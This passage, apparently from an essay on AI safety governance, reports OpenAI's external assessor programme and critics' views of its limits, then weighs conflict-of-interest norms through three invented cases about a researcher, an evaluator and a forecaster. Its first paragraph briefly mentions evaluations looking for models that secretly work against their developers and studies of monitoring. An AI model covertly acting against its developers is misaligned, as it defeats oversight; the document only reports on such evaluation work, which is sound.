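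OpenAI named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first four assessors on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says that, depending on the evaluation, they may receive source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, and may talk with the researchers responsible. Apollo will look for models that could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

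Critics thought this fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but agreed the programme did not meet Altman's pledge.

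Staff may also hesitate to use whatever access exists. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of the three researchers OpenAI fired in October, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information, and it disputed Balesni's account. Whoever is right, employees need written terms on what they may tell an evaluator. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that companies allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and disclosure of redactions and limits on access.

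### Three invented cases

#### A researcher who joins a safety team

Ines leaves a charity in Berkeley to study deceptive behaviour in models at a frontier AI company. Before she starts, she discloses her shares, steps down from a panel that awards grants to the company's critics, and publicly commits to resigning if the company releases a model over her team's written objection. Her former colleagues can argue with her choice without having to denounce it.

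Two years later the company does exactly that, and Ines stays. Her critics can now point to a broken commitment, which is a better basis for judging her than where she works. The first penalty might be a public question. If her answer is poor, people can stop relying on her assurances about the company. She might reply that confidentiality prevents her from giving her reasons, and it would then be hard to judge her conduct without asking her to breach her contract. An embedded evaluator who had seen the objection could help settle the matter.

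If Ines later applies to an evaluator, it could hire her to test other companies immediately and let her test her old employer after a year, provided she has sold her shares. This would partly preserve both her way back into the community and the evaluator's independence.

A defender of strict stigma would answer that the company has been able to show off a respectable safety researcher for two years, and that her condition did not stop the release. This objection is serious because Ines could follow most of these norms while helping to build something that her critics think will kill everyone. But her critics can address it without abandoning the norms. A campaign group may set a very strict threshold, such as never hiring anyone who has worked at a frontier company, as long as it announces the rule beforehand and doesn't extend it to Ines's friends.

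#### An evaluator who takes the company's money

Farid works for a firm that an AI company pays to test its models. His reports state the fee, which doesn't depend on the result, and the contract lets the firm publish without the company's approval. Apollo's policy allows this arrangement, but METR's does not. Judging Farid by his conduct supports Apollo's approach if outsiders can repeat the tests and check whether he was honest. If they can't because the model is secret, METR's approach is safer.

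Farid tests AI models, and his sister sells software for one of the companies that makes them. He should step aside from testing that company's models, even though he has done nothing wrong. This is compatible with the rule against judging people by their associations if everyone understands that recusal protects one decision from a conflict of interest and is not a judgment of his character. He can still test other companies' models and remain in good standing.

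Here the defender of stigma has a stronger case, because a ban on payment works even if Farid doesn't notice himself choosing a gentler word. Donors could replace the money at some firms, as they have at METR. But excluding everyone who depends on a company for anything would exclude METR too, and would leave nobody outside the companies to test models before release.

#### A forecaster who founds an automation firm

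Ruth spends three years forecasting AI progress at a group funded by safety donors. She comes to believe the danger is small and leaves to found a firm that automates accounting. Her contract includes the one-year terms described above. She tells the group about her plans, takes no unpublished data, and has never hidden her opinions.

Ruth has betrayed nobody, but her former colleagues can still say that the firm will do harm, decline to recommend it to job-seekers and refuse to invest. If she had copied private notes from researchers who spoke to her in confidence, she would have broken an agreement, and her old employer could reasonably refuse to work with her again. In either case, nobody would need to guess at her motives. If she sells the firm five years later and wants to forecast again, the group could take her back as long as she discloses her remaining investments.

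The defender of stigma would point out that Ruth's most valuable possession is what she learned, and no contract can make her forget it. Disapproval can discourage conduct that a contract doesn't cover. But a sceptical forecaster with no plans to found anything would also see what happened to Ruth and keep her doubts to herself.

These norms differ most from strict stigma in how they treat private life. A defender of strict stigma can accept fixed thresholds and public terms and still argue that friendship with Ines or Ruth makes their work easier, so their friends should be stigmatized too. The defender may be right that someone with no friends outside the company would enjoy the job less, but that person would also have nobody outside it to tell her that she should leave.
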